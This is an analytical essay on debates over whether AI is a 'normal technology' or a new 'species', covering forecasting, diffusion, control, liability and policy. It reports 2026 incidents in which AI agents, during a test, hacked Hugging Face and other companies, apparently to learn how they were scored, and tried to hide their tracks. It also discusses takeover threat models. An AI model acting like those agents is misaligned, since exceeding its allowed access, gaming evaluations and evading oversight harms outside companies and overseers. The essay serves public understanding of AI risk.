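Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and research might be able to show this. The risk of an asteroid hitting Earth is speculative until astronomers have measured the asteroid's path. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because more observation won't show that it is zero. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, to be by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly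 as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

The AI Futures Project doubts that this distinction works. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. New information about China's intentions towards Taiwan, for example, could change those estimates, just as new information about how future AI behaves could change estimates of AI risk. Governments still plan for nuclear war without agreeing on its probability.

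The group's main example is COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the rising curve of cases and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad scenarios rarely happen. Waiting for proof turned out to be a serious mistake. COVID-19 is a convenient choice, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. But its argument holds even if most alarms are false. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the true risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 10% should treat it as 5% until she learns more.

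Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend inaction. Their essay calls for research on risks, monitoring of AI failures and stronger defences, so AI Futures Project goes too far in reading them as asking policymakers to ignore black swans (rare disasters that nobody's model predicts). The dispute is about burdensome restrictions that might backfire, and uncertainty alone cannot justify those either.

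The asteroid example is also less reassuring than it looks. Astronomers could settle the question years before any collision by watching the sky, but the question about AI might not be settled until the catastrophe happens.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the most developed case that the framing is misleading. It criticises both utopian and dystopian visions of AI for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They accept that it may transform society, but expect this to take decades and people to stay in control. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without ruling out worse ones, and explicitly leave out military AI.

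They expect the transformation to be slow because a new AI method has to go through several stages before it changes much:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the method into products.
3. Adoption: a person or a firm starts to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

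Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised their workers. AI use can also look more widespread than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

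People have more reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next tool for longer.

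Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control very capable AI without perfecting its goals, as long as they limit its power. They borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving a program access only to the files it needs, stopping it automatically when something looks wrong, and making its actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because someone who approves thousands a day soon stops reading them.

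They expect companies to do most of this out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong safety record, became the market leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed. Their counterexample is social media, where companies had less reason to be careful because a teenager's depression is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car. They therefore want regulation where the market fails.

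### Objections to the normal technology view

AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious hospitals, will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. Such figures show that people will try AI quickly, but they are weaker evidence that people will hand over control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment.

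AI Futures Project has a better argument about the AI companies. These companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and want it to speed up their own research. If AI began to improve AI inside one company, slow adoption by dentists or farmers would not matter. AI Futures Project expected this to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automated research is more likely than a sudden jump. AI Futures Project accepts that the change would be gradual, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

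Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better research is not the same as power, because the resulting system would still need access to money, machines and people. The AI Futures Project thinks security measures can limit that access only while AI remains near the human level. It compares ordinary security with espionage, where an agency needs good passwords but must also make sure its own employees aren't working for the other side.

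The word "normal" has also drawn objections. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology isn't necessarily normal just because its effects are gradual. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, makes a similar complaint about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. Most people would not call such a system normal, even if the executives were still free to ignore it.

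Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their view is an account of how AI and society affect each other, not any particular forecast. This makes the view more flexible but also harder to test, because almost any future could fit an account in which methods, products and institutions influence one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay made two predictions that people can check: that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human forecasters are already almost as accurate as chance allows. AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit there, and points out that the fastest runner's speed of about 25 miles an hour is not a limit on how fast anything can move. The prediction about persuasion is difficult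 to test fairly, because an experiment in talking people out of £20 is weak evidence about talking a guard into opening a door, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out.

### After the incidents of 2026

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models before release, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed how uneven AI abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

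These are significant concessions. The original essay relied on the idea that a system must prove itself in harmless settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic's agents had hacked four other companies and Meta's had hacked one.

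Narayanan and Kapoor still think their main approach has held up. They argue that known control methods, which OpenAI did not use, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also see the incidents as evidence that dangerous behaviour appears gradually. The agents did little serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. The fierce public reaction also gives companies a reason to improve. But control methods have to keep up with AI's abilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor want more investment in these methods.

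Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was much less reassured. The Nation quotes her as writing that the incident feels like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that later groups of agents could hide better and companies could cover up the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's reading is weakest here, because a series of small, visible failures is useful only if people respond to them and later failures remain visible.

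Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "normal" in a less comforting sense. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined "normal accident" in the 1980s for disasters in complex systems where small faults combine faster than operators can understand them, such as the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called them normal because he thought the design of the systems made them inevitable. So even if AI is a normal technology, a normal accident involving it could kill a great many people.

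### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that the debate starts from the wrong comparison, because a large model is more like writing, printing, a market or a bureaucracy than an intelligent agent. All of these let people use information that others have collected. The price of wheat, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat, and someone can use it without meeting any of them. A language model summarises a huge amount of human writing, which people can use by asking it questions.

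On this view, asking whether a chatbot is more intelligent than a person is like asking whether a library is. A library contains far more knowledge than any of its readers, but nobody expects it to replace them. The more useful questions are about people, such as who owns the model, whose writing it draws on, whether the writers get paid, and whether everyone's work becomes more alike. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who expect AGI to sweep away existing institutions, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

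The comparison to a library suits a model that answers questions, but it fits agents less well. Unlike a library, an agent can break into another computer system to get information it lacks. Developers also reward models for solving problems, and this training can lead a model to a solution that no human had written down.

Cultural technologies can also disempower people without having any desires. When English common land was enclosed, villagers lost their grazing rights through property law, paperwork and markets. If AI is a cultural technology, the fear of a robot invasion looks misplaced, but the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues looks more plausible.

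### Whether the framing hides the companies

Some critics say the species framing makes AI seem responsible for what companies do. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and hides more important issues. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that even METR's researchers described agents as "misleading" or "colluding", and recommends a podcast on where human responsibility lay.

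The complaint is fair about many headlines. "Agents escape" leaves out that OpenAI chose the test, ran the agents and built the barriers that failed.

However, avoiding all talk of goals would make an AI's behavior harder to predict and explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. Similarly, saying that the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored explains why they attacked Hugging Face rather than an unrelated company. People can describe an AI's goals and still hold its owner responsible.

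Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is generally liable for the harm it does, even if they took every care. Calling AI a dangerous species could therefore support stricter liability for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the species framing, also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

### Marketing and lobbying

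Critics also argue that talk of superintelligence serves the people who sell AI, because it makes their products sound powerful and can help them get the regulation they want. An article in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that AI companies give up less by warning of a hypothetical danger than by dealing with the harm they already cause. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower development of powerful AI. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that this agreement between rivals made people sceptical of their motives.

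Large companies could plausibly benefit if the government required an expensive licence to build advanced AI, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford it and a new competitor might not. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such rules would concentrate the market.

But companies don't always behave as this theory predicts. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. A company that secretly wanted strict rules about catastrophe would have had little reason to oppose this bill. Still, companies may prefer to talk about distant dangers while opposing any rule that costs them money now.

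Many of the people who have warned about AI, including Butler and Turing, had nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and risked losing shares worth about $2 million, according to Sözcü. OpenAI later let him keep them. Campaigners may also want attention or donations, but people's motives don't determine whether their warnings are true.

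### Distraction from present harms

Critics also say that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does today, such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to Emma Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

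Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which should have fallen if catastrophe stories distract people from those harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms overall.

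Hoes called the catastrophe stories "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she had no obvious wish to defend them. Her co-author Fabrizio Gilardi said in the University of Zurich announcement that public debate should not be "either-or".

The experiments are good evidence about what ordinary people say just after reading a headline. They are weaker evidence about how politicians, journalists and charities divide their limited time and money. A parliament that spends a year on a superintelligence bill may have no time left for one on automated hiring, even if every member cares about both. A survey of individual worries can't detect this kind of distraction. Researchers would have to track budgets, newspaper coverage and legislation over time.

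The framing may be poor at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations that want more public involvement in AI policy, so they know the subject well but are not neutral.

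Past campaigns have combined near and distant dangers. In the late 1950s, scientists in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. Parents could imagine poison in their children's milk more easily than a nuclear war. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests reduced the fallout and slightly limited the arms race.

### Kokotajlo's species with owners

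Kokotajlo's September 2026 warning expresses the fears of both sides in the dispute between people who fear AI and people who fear companies. He thinks companies may fail to control their AI, but he also fears that they will succeed and leave a new species obeying "a tiny handful of people". In the post that CBS News quoted, he wrote that the second outcome would be the most intense concentration of power in human history.

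In the second fear, the owners are the main threat, so the charge that the species framing lets companies escape blame doesn't apply. The word "species" is also less apt here, because a rival species would pursue its own interests, while these superintelligences would pursue their owners'. They would be more like an army that never refuses an order, and soldiers' ability to refuse has been one of the main protections against dictators.

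Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power. They rank inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy above an AI takeover because they expect people to use AI to advance their own interests. They and those who fear a takeover can therefore agree that a few companies should not control the most powerful AI, even if they disagree about whether that AI could ever escape control.

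### Limits on AI or resilience to it

People who accept the species framing usually conclude that nobody should create the species, at least for now. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works with Tegmark at the Future of Life Institute, takes this position in *Keep the Future Human*. He worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but is not general and does not act by itself, while a self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre would allow powerful tools like these and restrict systems that have all three properties, with legal caps on computing power and strict liability for developers.

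Kokotajlo's group proposes a "Plan A" that, according to Sözcü, would use international regulation to postpone superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. Scientists and auditors would get access to AI companies' models and data centres, and governments would tax income from automation and pay cash to people who lose their jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Banks and hospitals would get better protection against hacking, companies would have to report accidents, and the law would protect employees who reveal dangers. Laboratories that sell DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the buyer had used AI. The essay also supports ordinary regulation of particular uses, such as medical devices and cars. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the essay's arguments against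 drastic intervention do not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or job losses.

Many of these measures, including inspectors, accident reports, stronger computer security and liability, would be useful against both a rival species and a careless company. People also don't need to agree on the odds. Patel expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate, but despite their different estimates, they agreed that the world needs a serious plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is necessary.

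The two views conflict most over who should have powerful AI. If AI could become a rival, it is safer for very few organisations to have it, or none. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a tool, argue that wide access is safer, because defenders need AI as much as attackers do and a fault in one dominant model would affect everyone who relied on it. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because so many computers ran Windows. They also doubt that governments could enforce a restriction for long, since the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Supporters of limits can reply that the most advanced chips still depend on very few suppliers, which makes the largest projects easier to control than small ones.

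Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, publishing models openly could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend cautious support for open models and a readiness to change course. Changing course works for a policy such as a subsidy, which a government can cancel, but less well for the models themselves, because no government can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A ban is easier to reverse, though repealing it would not help patients who had already died waiting for a drug that AI might have helped to find.
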